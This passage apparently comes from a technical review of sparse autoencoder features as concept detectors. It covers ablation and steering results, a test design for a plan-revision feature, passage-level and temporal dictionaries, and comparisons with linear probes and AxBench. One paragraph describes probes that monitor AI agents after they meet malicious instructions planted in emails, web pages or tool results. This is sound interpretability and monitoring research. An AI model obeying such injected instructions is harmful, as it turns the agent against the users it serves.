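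The effects on generated text are harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues had Gemma and Llama write stories and used two language models to rate them. They left out GPT-2 Small because it couldn't write coherently enough. In Llama, ablation lowered the ratings for characters, events and world by 1.53, 1.20 and 1.03 points, compared with 0.11 or less for random sets of features. In Gemma, the ratings fell by 1.86, 1.40 and 1.27 points, compared with 0.36 to 0.44 for random sets. After ablation, Llama could respond to a prompt for a story about repairing a bicycle with an explanation of how to repair one.

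Results on question sets were more mixed. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy in choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 percentage points more than random ablation in Gemma and 6.4 points more in Llama. Accuracy on elementary science questions didn't fall more than with random ablation in either model, so the damage wasn't general. Gemma also lost between 5.0 and 7.6 points on Russian, Chinese and Hindi versions of the stories, although the researchers had selected the features with English texts. Llama showed no clear loss in those languages. Gemma's losses on the translated stories suggest that it uses at least some of the selected features for more than processing English wording.

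Many of the labels were vague, and some described grammar or punctuation instead of stories. One Gemma feature labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, and features with similar labels reached 0.81 in Llama and 0.72 in GPT-2 Small. These features may correlate with narrativity only because stories have shorter sentences, and therefore more full stops, than explanations of the same length. Alternatively, the labels may describe only where the features are active. The vector at a full stop can contain a summary of the sentence, so a feature could be active there because of what the sentence describes. Comparing stories and explanations with the same number and placement of full stops would help distinguish these possibilities.

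Liu and colleagues also grouped the features by the property they correlated with most: characters, events, or the world of the story. Ablating the character features damaged the sequence of events more than ablating the event features did, and ablation had no selective effect for the world of the story. So the features that correlate most with a property don't necessarily control it. Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to whole sets of features, so the study doesn't show that any single feature can detect narrativity.

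### Why steering success is weak evidence for a detector

A detector uses a feature's read direction, while steering uses its write direction, and the two can differ. So even if adding a feature's write direction makes a model revise its plans, the feature may not detect revisions.

In the earlier absorption example, the general feature for changes of plan has the write direction (1, 0) but the read direction (1, −1), so it is inactive on changes of route. Adding (1, 0) to the residual stream could make the model write about all kinds of changed plans, even though the detector would miss every change of route.

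A cue can also cause the behaviour that it usually accompanies. Ma and colleagues describe how steering with a feature for "wait" would make the model more likely to write that word. The model may well then reconsider, because reconsideration often follows "wait" in text. The steering would seem to have activated reconsideration directly, although the feature responds only to the word.

Their own steering experiment was small and inconclusive. They strengthened three features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with it. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. Two of the science results are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output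 in general. Such a failure is weak evidence about what the features detect.

Scoring methods can also make steering look more effective than it is. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how far each steered text moved towards the feature's concept, with 50 meaning no change. They tried at least five steering strengths per feature and kept the best score. If ratings varied randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the best of five would average about 62. A single feature's score of 60 could therefore be due to chance, though this matters less when comparing dictionaries scored the same way.

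Some features can be used for both detection and steering. Andrylie and colleagues found features for particular languages that identified the language of a text, and strengthening these features could shift the model's output towards that language, though the researchers tested detection and steering in separate experiments. A feature may also detect a concept well but have no effect when steered, because later layers either don't use it or get the same information from other features. Such a feature still works well for someone who only wants to search documents.

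### A test sheet for the plan-revision feature

The following four kinds of text vary the cues and the meaning separately. The feature and threshold should be final before the test begins.

| Kind of text | Example | Expected response | Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision with cues | "Wait, the bridge is closed. Let's take the ferry instead." | Active | Inactive | Threshold too high, or a narrower feature covers these cases |
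| Revision without cues | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | About as active as with cues | Inactive or much weaker | The feature follows a cue, or only one language or genre |
| Cues without revision | "Please wait by the entrance." | Inactive | Active | The feature follows a word or phrase |
| Plans without cues or revision | "We'll cross the pass on Monday and reach the coast on Friday." | Inactive | Active | The feature follows plans or travel in general |

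The second kind should include translations and several genres. The cues for the third should include the tokens that activate the candidate feature most strongly, not just obvious words. Negated and hypothetical revisions belong in a separate group, because a feature for the concept may correctly activate on them.

Here is how three invented features might respond to 50 texts of each kind:

| Feature | Revision with cues | Revision without cues | Cues without revision | Neither | Probably follows |
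|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 48 | 3 | 44 | 1 | The word "wait" |
| T | 45 | 43 | 8 | 39 | Plans in general |
| R | 42 | 36 | 3 | 4 | Revision of a plan |

The two middle columns show that W is useless for finding meaning, even though it looks best on the first and last kinds alone, with 96 per cent recall and one false alarm. R is the only candidate worth keeping. Its recall without cues is uncertain, because 36 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from 58 to 83 per cent. Its seven false alarms don't give its precision on real documents either, because the test contains far more misleading sentences than a normal transcript. Measuring that precision requires running R on unselected text and reading what it flags.

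## Dictionaries trained on passages instead of tokens

In the cue-free test by Wang and colleagues, a passage-level feature found about two-thirds of the passages that revised a plan, while token-level features found almost none. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on the same text and the same layer of the same language model, but the token-level SAE reconstructed the vector at a single token, while the passage-level SAE reconstructed the average vector of a whole passage. Other researchers keep the single token as the unit but change the training so that some features stay active for longer.

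### What averaging removes

Suppose the vector at each token is the sum of a part *c* that stays the same throughout a passage and a part $e_t$ that changes from token to token. The average over *n* tokens is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(c + e_t) = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$$

If the changing parts are unrelated to one another and favour no direction, they mostly cancel out, and their average over *n* tokens has about 1/*n* of the squared length of one of them. For example, if *c* has length 1 and each $e_t$ has length 3 and is at right angles to *c*, then *c* makes up 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the total squared length at a single token. In an average over 100 tokens, it makes up about 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92 per cent.

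A token-level SAE therefore has to use most of its active features to represent the changing part, including the current word and the likely next one. An SAE trained on averages gains little from such features. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in a signal through and blocks fast ones.

Two experiments suggest that a substantial part of the vector lasts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after an ordinary SAE feature becomes active, later vectors keep pointing partly in its direction. The effect lasts longer in real documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, without sparsity, to predict the average vector of one passage from that of the adjacent passage. The network's predictions explained 68 per cent of the variance, even though the language model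 had processed the two passages separately.

But some properties that persist through a passage have nothing to do with its meaning. Two passages from the same Python file share indentation and brackets, and a bullet point on every line survives averaging as easily as a subject does. Wang and colleagues make the same point about words and formatting, so they also test a different training target.

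### Encouraging neighbouring tokens to share features

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep one set of activations per token but reserve 20 per cent of the features for content that should last. They call these the high-level features. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

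The high-level features have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can alone ($\hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}$), and all the features together have to reconstruct it in full ($\hat{x}_t$). The last term compares neighbouring tokens. For a batch of *N* tokens from different texts, let $z_i$ be the high-level activations at token *i* and $z'_i$ those at the token just before it. With *s* for cosine similarity, half of the term is

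$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(z_i,\,z'_j)}}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The term is small when each token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles tokens from other texts. In a batch of two, similarities of 0.9 to the right predecessor and 0.1 to the wrong one give a loss of 0.37. If the high-level features were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The SAE can't lower the loss by learning features that never change.

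Bhalla and colleagues trained these dictionaries on layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. They then fitted linear probes (classifiers trained with labels) to the activations on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes predicted the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal features predicted the subject and question better than ordinary ones, with little or no loss on part of speech.

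In Pythia-160M, replacing the last term of the loss with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on subjects and 10 on questions. Comparing each token with a random one from up to 24 tokens back, instead of its neighbour, raised accuracy on questions by 11 points, lowered it on parts of speech by 10 and hardly changed it on subjects. Comparing more distant tokens therefore seems to help features recognise a particular text more than its topic.

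These tests suit a method that rewards lasting features, because a subject such as European history lasts for the whole question, whereas a change of plan may last for only one clause. The features can also last too long. When the researchers joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin, some features stayed active in later texts where they didn't belong, which would produce false matches in a search.

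Independent tests of Temporal SAEs have given mixed results. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* retrained them on the same two models and measured how sharply feature activations change between neighbouring tokens; lower values mean smoother activity.

| Model | Study | High-level features | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.10 | 0.15 |
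| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The Gemma result held up, but in Pythia-160M the features meant to be lasting were more erratic than the others. Wang and colleagues trained a Temporal SAE on a larger model and judged 16.8 per cent of its features to be high-level, about the same as the 17.2 per cent for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses Temporal SAEs to track reasoning features during reinforcement learning, but doesn't test the claims made for them.

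### Letting each feature set its own timescale

Bhalla and colleagues decide in advance how many features should last. A Persistent SAE instead learns a coefficient $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature *j*. At every token the encoder produces an activation $a_j$, and the SAE mixes it into a running state $h_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder uses the states, not the activations, to reconstruct the token's vector. The loss has no term for meaning. Training raises a feature's coefficient if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct later tokens, and lowers it otherwise.

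If a feature's activation is 6 at one token and 0 afterwards, a coefficient of 0.1 gives it a state of 5.4 at that token and 0.54 at the next. With a coefficient of 0.9, the state is only 0.6 at that token and takes between six and seven tokens to fall by half. If the activation instead stays at 6 for 20 tokens, the slow feature's state climbs to 5.3. Slow features therefore respond much more strongly to sustained activation than to a brief event.

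Most features were fast. The researchers called the 1 per cent with the highest coefficients slow, and tested them on MMLU questions joined together so that the subject kept changing. Probes that took features in order from slowest to fastest predicted the current subject nearly as well as probes whose features the researchers chose using subject labels. So researchers can use the coefficients to shortlist features for a theme before labelling any sentences.

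Slow features would be harder to find by searching their labels. In Gemma-2-2B, labels predicted the activity of slow features with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast ones. Slow features also become active relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, so a label writer who looks only at the active tokens could easily mistake a slow feature for one about commas.

One experiment compared fast and slow features for monitoring AI agents. The researchers ran Gemma-2-2B on records of agents that had encountered a malicious instruction in an email, web page or tool result but had not carried it out. They trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAE features gave the best signal at the start, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. A monitor needs this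 memory of earlier text when the agent acts much later. For locating an event in a transcript, the activation $a_j$ is better, because the memory spreads one match over many sentences.

All of these results come from two small models. The probes used groups of features, so the results don't show that any single slow feature would make a good detector.

### Reconstructing the average of a turn

Der and colleagues change only the input. They average the vectors over one turn of a conversation and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct that average:

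$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert_2^2$$

A feature lowers this loss if it accounts for part of the average over the whole turn. The researchers used layer 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.6 million turns from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The dictionary has 32,768 features, and an average of 128 are active per turn. A long turn therefore has about as many active features as a short one, whereas a token-level dictionary produces a new set at every token.

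The next table gives the reconstruction error as a share of the vectors' squared length, so an all-zero reconstruction would score 1.

| Dictionary | Error on averaged turns | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

Each of the first two dictionaries works well only on the kind of vector it was trained on. On single tokens, the turn-averaged dictionary has a higher reconstruction error than a vector of zeros would. The nested dictionary, which is trained to reconstruct the average of a turn with half of its features and each token with all of them, has low error on both.

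The tests that compared maximum and sum pooling also included the turn-averaged dictionary. A language model judged its lists of feature labels more complete than the alternatives in 87.9 per cent of pairwise comparisons on average, and in 79.7 per cent of comparisons with token-level features pooled by their maximum. The nested dictionary's lists won only 31.5 per cent, despite its low errors. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged labels, against 95.0 per cent with the token-level maximum, because averaging had removed details that distinguish one turn from another.

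The figure of 87.9 per cent depends on the judge. Der and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models as judges, each with and without the start of an answer supplied, and the turn-averaged lists won 49, 63, 83 and 83 per cent of the time. The lowest figure comes from the judge whose choices fell to chance, but the other three still differ by 20 points. A check without a judge measured how closely the labels matched a summary of the turn. The turn-averaged features had a much smaller lead there, scoring 0.663 against 0.647 for the summed token-level features.

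The labelling method may also favour the turn-averaged features. The label writer was given whole turns for these features, but individual tokens with their activations for the token-level features. Labels written from whole turns will score higher on a test of tone, structure and purpose, even if the features themselves are no better.

In one example, a chatbot claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the token-level features concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged feature may detect the error or only the type of puzzle. The examples that Der and colleagues print for it are wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle, and a feature for the puzzle alone would have similar examples if the chatbot usually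 gets such puzzles wrong. Testing the feature on the correct answer, 88, would distinguish the two explanations.

Another result shows that these labels can mislead. The researchers compared a chatbot's answers when it was told to invent facts with its answers when it was told to admit uncertainty. The turn-averaged feature most strongly associated with the invented answers was labelled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite of what the chatbot had been told to do.

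Der and colleagues also treated two whole documents as single turns, although these were about 150 times longer than the average turn in training. For an investment report of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged features included one for macroeconomics, which the summed token-level features did not include. For a computer graphics paper of 30,023 tokens, only the turn-averaged and nested dictionaries produced a feature for computer graphics.

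The researchers chose these two documents by hand from a pool of about 50. The lists may also contain false matches. The graphics paper is about drawing blades of grass in real time, and its opening doesn't mention neural networks, yet all three dictionaries produced features for deep learning. Der and colleagues count deep learning among the aspects of the paper that the features found. The examples suggest that a dictionary trained on turns can still pick out broad subjects in a long document, but they don't show how often it is right.

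### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

Wang and colleagues separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the training target. They took pairs of adjacent passages, A and B, from the same document and ran each through the language model on its own, so that neither could influence the other's vectors. Passages were 32 to 512 tokens long. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the average vectors and $g(\mu)$ for the SAE's output, the two main losses are

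$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert g(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\right)$$

leaving out a small term that revives inactive features. The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average it receives, as a turn-averaged SAE does. The Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the average of the neighbouring passage. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both, and uses half of its features for the prediction.

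To see what the Cross-Chunk loss rewards, suppose each average is the sum of a shared part *T* and a part of its own, so that $\mu_A = T + S_A$ and $\mu_B = T + S_B$. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are unrelated and average to zero, and the SAE outputs *T* plus some fraction *k* of $S_A$, its expected loss in predicting B is

$$E\lVert S_B \rVert_2^2 + k^2\,E\lVert S_A \rVert_2^2$$

This is lowest when *k* is 0, so training pushes the SAE to drop everything that belongs to passage A alone. The Mean-Chunk loss is lowest when *k* is 1. Dropping $S_A$ removes incidental wording, but it also removes meaning that has no effect on the next passage, such as a change of plan that doesn't come up again there.

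All the dictionaries were trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of mixed text. The researchers sampled 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and gave a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature, all from different documents. A feature counted as high-level if one meaning or function explained at least six of the texts and no rule about wording or format was enough to explain the pattern. Of the sampled features, 34.8 per cent were high-level for Mean-Chunk and 17.2 per cent for BatchTopK. With samples of this size, chance can't explain the gap.

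The test may be biased against token-level features, because the judge saw no activation values and so may have struggled to recognise a feature that responds to one clause in a longer text. Even so, the result agrees with that of Der and colleagues, who used a different model, text and judge. It is the closest thing to a replication of turn-averaging. Nobody seems to have repeated the Cross-Chunk experiments independently. About two-thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed the test, so a user can't assume that a feature follows meaning just because it comes from a passage-level dictionary.

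Wang and colleagues tested retrieval by taking one passage as a query and looking for another from the same document among 749 candidates of equal length. The two passages could share at most 10 per cent of their combined distinct words, so two passages with 60 distinct words each could have at most 10 in common. The researchers ranked the candidates by the similarity of their feature activations to the query's and counted a success if the right one came in the top five, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Cross-Chunk succeeded in 77.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.1 per cent for Temporal, the best token-level dictionary.

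This is a good result for finding related passages that use different words, but the task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training, which also rewards whatever two passages of one document share. That can include an author's style or a file's layout. The ranking also uses all 65,536 features at once, so it is weak evidence about any single feature.

Results on scientific papers suggest that predicting the neighbouring passage improves whole sets of activations, while averaging alone doesn't. For each of 2,048 papers, the researchers checked how many of the ten papers with the most similar activations came from the same field. The share was 70.6 per cent for Cross-Chunk, 66.7 for BatchTopK and 66.6 for Mean-Chunk. But Mean-Chunk did best at detecting reasoning without cues, where the passage's own content matters more than what it shares with the next one.

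Two other designs aim to isolate what is new in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) splits each vector into a part that can be predicted from the earlier text and a part that can't, and reports that this method identifies boundaries between events. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes one step of written reasoning together with the steps before it. The decoder also receives those earlier steps, so the features only need to represent what the new step adds. Both designs are promising for detecting a change of plan, because it is usually new information when it happens. But the step-level design is for written reasoning, and the *Priors in Time* method adds about a billion parameters at the dictionary size tested in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. At that size, it also reconstructed vectors less accurately than a Persistent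 SAE.

### What happens to a brief mention

A passage-level score doesn't show where in the passage the meaning occurs, and a short mention may not affect the score at all. Suppose a mention of a change of plan adds 6 to a feature's value at only three tokens. This raises the average by 0.9 in a 20-token sentence, by 0.14 in a 128-token passage and by less than 0.001 in a 27,000-token document, so a threshold of 0.5 would detect the mention only in the sentence.

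Detection can be better than this for real mentions, because attention carries information about the change into later tokens. But the passages in the cue-free test were also unusually favourable, since Wang and colleagues had asked for texts in which the revision of a plan extended over at least two stretches of 128 tokens. The feature found 66 per cent of those, but that rate may not hold for single-sentence revisions in a long meeting.

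Overlapping passages recover some of the position. A program can score tokens 1 to 64, then 17 to 80, and so on, and look for the 16-token steps at which the score rises and falls. The encoder also allows a closer look, because everything before its cut-off is a simple sum. With *w* for the feature's read direction and *b* for its offset,

$$w \cdot \bar{x} + b = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot x_t$$

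so each token contributes $w \cdot x_t / n$ to the score, and the tokens with unusually large contributions are the likeliest location. This is exact as arithmetic but untested as a way to find mentions. The high error of turn-averaged dictionaries on single tokens is a reason to check the results by reading the text.

The designs differ in how much of this work they require:

| Dictionary | What the encoder receives | What training rewards | Smallest unit with its own score |
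|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | One token's vector | Features that neighbouring tokens share | Token |
| Persistent | One token's vector | Features that last as long as they help reconstruction | Token |
| Turn-averaged, Mean-Chunk | The average of a passage | Whatever contributes to the whole passage | Passage |
| Cross-Chunk | The average of a passage | What the passage shares with its neighbour | Passage |

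### When to train such a dictionary

A token-level dictionary with max pooling is better for detecting a brief event, such as one speaker changing a plan, because it gives the event's position and surrounding text doesn't dilute the score. A passage-level dictionary is worth considering for a tone, topic or line of reasoning that runs through a paragraph or more. Cross-Chunk training makes most sense for finding passages related to a given one.

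Even for a theme, pooling features from an existing dictionary is a sensible first step. It takes little work, and testing on labelled passages will show whether it is good enough. Passages without the usual cues are the most informative, because Wang and colleagues' token-level features failed on them. If pooled features also miss most of these passages, the next step is a new dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues have released their Temporal SAEs for only two small models, so most users would have to train their own. Der and colleagues trained the dictionary in the main comparison with three passes through their averaged turns, each taking about an hour and a half on four H100 processors.

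The training text should resemble the text to be searched. When Der and colleagues trained only on a chatbot's answers, the error at layer 16 of 28 was 0.123 on answers but 0.294 on users' messages. Training on both brought the error to 0.122 for each. If the theme may take up anything from a few sentences to a page, a mixture of passage lengths, like that of Wang and colleagues, is safer than one fixed length. The background corpus used to set the threshold then needs passages of the same lengths.

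A search can also use the two kinds of dictionary in sequence. A transcript of half a million tokens contains about 3,900 passages of 128 tokens. If a passage-level detector flags 5 per cent of them, a person has to read about 195 passages, or 50 of the transcript's thousand pages, and can use token-level features to decide where to look in each. The second step can't recover what the first one missed, so if the detector finds 66 per cent of the cases and the second step keeps 90 per cent of those, the search finds 59 per cent overall. Reading a random sample of the unflagged passages gives an estimate of how many cases the detector missed, though the sample has to be large if the cases are rare.

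## How feature detectors compare with simpler methods

A feature detector for changes of plan is worth building only if it finds cases that a simpler method would miss, or shows its user something that the simpler method doesn't. The main alternatives are word counts, sentence embeddings, linear probes and prompting a language model directly.

### What each method needs

A *bag-of-words* classifier counts the words in a sentence and learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. It can process a thousand-page transcript in seconds, and its weights show which words it relies on. But it will miss a sentence like "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" unless it has learned those words from the labelled examples.

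Sentence embeddings let a user rank sentences by similarity to a query such as "someone changes a plan" without labelling anything. The ranking tends to follow subject matter, so a remark about how hard it is to change plans may come above a sentence in which someone changes one.

A linear probe gives a weight to every coordinate of the residual stream vector. The simplest kind, the *difference in means*, subtracts the average vector of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it:

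$$w = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot x$$

An SAE feature uses the same kind of product, but its direction comes from training without labels.

Asking a language model about each sentence requires only a written definition of the concept, but it takes the most compute. A transcript of half a million tokens has about 25,000 sentences of 20 tokens. If each question also includes 200 tokens of earlier text and 100 tokens of instructions, the model reads 8 million tokens, 16 times the length of the transcript. Asking about several sentences at once reduces the total.

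| Method | Labels needed | Running cost | What a user can inspect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Dozens to hundreds | Very low | The weight of every word | Misses rewordings and flags cues |
| Sentence embeddings | None for a query | One pass of a small model | The closest texts, but not why they are close | Matches the subject instead of the concept |
| Linear probe | Dozens to hundreds | The language model up to one layer | The texts and tokens that score highest | Learns any difference between the labelled groups |
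| SAE feature | None to search by label, dozens to choose well | As for a probe, plus the encoder | The same, plus a ready-made label | Wrong label, or no suitable feature |
| Language model asked directly | None | Often many times the length of the text | Its answers and the reasons it gives | Answers change with the wording of the question |

All five methods need some labelled sentences for testing. The amount of computation needed to detect a feature depends on the type of SAE. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a single ReLU or JumpReLU feature takes 4,096 multiplications per token. A TopK feature requires running the whole encoder, because its activation depends on the values of the other features. With 65,536 features, that takes about 268 million multiplications per token.

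### Features against probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is the broadest comparison of features with probes. Its 113 yes-or-no tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training examples per task. For the SAE classifiers, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For the probes, they trained five kinds of classifier on the model's own vectors.

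The researchers then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best method and separate test data to measure it. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result fell slightly. An extra method can make results worse because it sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck.

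On average, the SAE classifiers gave no meaningful improvement at any level of label scarcity, class imbalance or label noise tested. The researchers chose these conditions because SAE features might be expected to help more when labels are scarce or unreliable. They used as few as two training examples and classes as uneven as 5 to 95 per cent, and in a separate test they flipped up to half of the training labels.

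Features also did worse than probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature separated English sentences containing "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was only 0.64. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The whole-text probe that reduced the SAE classifiers' advantage from pooling has two learned vectors, *q* and *v*:

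$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j \cdot q}}\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

The vector *q* determines how much each token counts, and *v* determines what the probe measures at that token. Such a probe can concentrate on the three words in which a plan changes, much as taking a feature's maximum activation does. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a LessWrong post, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

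The features did reveal problems in the data. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature that responded mainly to full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the ordinary probe pointed to the same problem when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it scored highest.

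Another feature seemed to identify ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25 per cent of 1,000 sentences. On these disputed sentences, the feature matched the vote much more often than the probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the feature must have done worse than the probe on the undisputed ones. For example, if it was 30 percentage points more accurate on the disputed quarter, it was about 10 points less accurate on the other three-quarters.

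### Choosing a feature by its label

*AxBench* tests how well methods detect 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express it, and each method that needed training had 144 labelled examples. The test texts, about 72 per concept, include difficult negative examples that use a related word in a different sense. The next table gives the average AUROC over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

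| Method | Uses the 144 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Language model asked directly | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature with the best score on the examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose label names the concept | No | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries, but choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of by its published label closes about 90% of the gap to the probe. Most of the gap therefore comes from labels that don't match what their features do. AxBench acknowledges that the labelling method favours concepts tied to particular tokens and often misses abstract ones.

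For rare concepts, small differences in AUROC can matter. Suppose scores followed bell curves of equal width and a user allowed a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. An AUROC of 0.940 would mean a recall of about 45 per cent, 0.917 would mean 36 per cent, and 0.695 would mean 5 per cent. In a text with 20 changes of plan, detectors with these AUROCs would find about nine, seven and one. AxBench also tested the methods on data where only about 1 per cent of texts had the concept, and their ranking changed little.

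AxBench's data may inflate the scores of every method that used the examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, but the Gemma models themselves wrote the ordinary texts without it. A classifier could therefore get part of its score by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. This may be why word counts did so well, and AxBench notes that they exploit statistical biases in generated text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the difficult negatives, which limits the problem.

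*Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 reply, argues in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This claim is about steering, the other half of AxBench, so it doesn't overturn the detection results.

### Other tests of known concepts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team described linear probes as very effective and needing little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

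*SAEBench* (2025) is a suite of tests for SAEs that includes classification with a few features, the quality of automatic labels, feature absorption, and the removal of misleading correlations from a classifier. Its scores can help a user choose between two SAEs, but a good score doesn't mean that an SAE beats a word count. The choice of SAE also may not matter much for detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better at classification, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

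One possible reason for the negative results is that dictionaries lack many of the directions a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. If a language model has a direction for changes of plan but the dictionary doesn't include it, a probe can still learn that direction from examples.

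### Exploring a collection without a question in mind

All the tests so far start from a concept that somebody has already named, but Jiang and colleagues built their toolkit largely for cases where nobody has named one. The toolkit scores every document on each feature, and the user looks for patterns among tens of thousands of features.

To compare collections, the toolkit subtracts the share of documents that activate a feature in one collection from the share in another. The researchers first tried this on collections with known differences, such as film genres or the tone of a chatbot's answers. They gave each of the top five features a score of 1 if it matched the true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was unrelated. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for chatbot tones.

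They then compared different chatbots' answers to the same prompts, using the features to propose differences. One proposal was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than other leading models, and a language model that checked the answers found a difference of 20 percentage points. On average, the differences proposed from features were larger than those from two methods that used only language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. The saving is greatest with many collections, because the feature scores can be reused, while a language model has to reread the answers for each comparison.

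The toolkit still depends on language models to relabel the top 200 features, summarise them and check the resulting claims. Its result therefore favours combining features with a language model over using a language model alone.

It also looks for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

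Here $p(i)$ is the fraction of documents with feature *i*, and $p(i,j)$ is the fraction with both features. The NPMI is 0 if the features occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If two features each occur in 12 of 1,000 documents and occur together in 10, their NPMI is 0.92. The toolkit then discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an odd combination of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. A method using sparse autoencoder features found the combination. A language model that read the whole collection found it in only some of ten random orderings of the texts. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open chatbot, the method linked mathematical prompts with a feature for "hope" in the answers because of the sentence "I hope it is correct". Further tests showed that Tulu-3 had learned to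 add this sentence, even to some answers about code.

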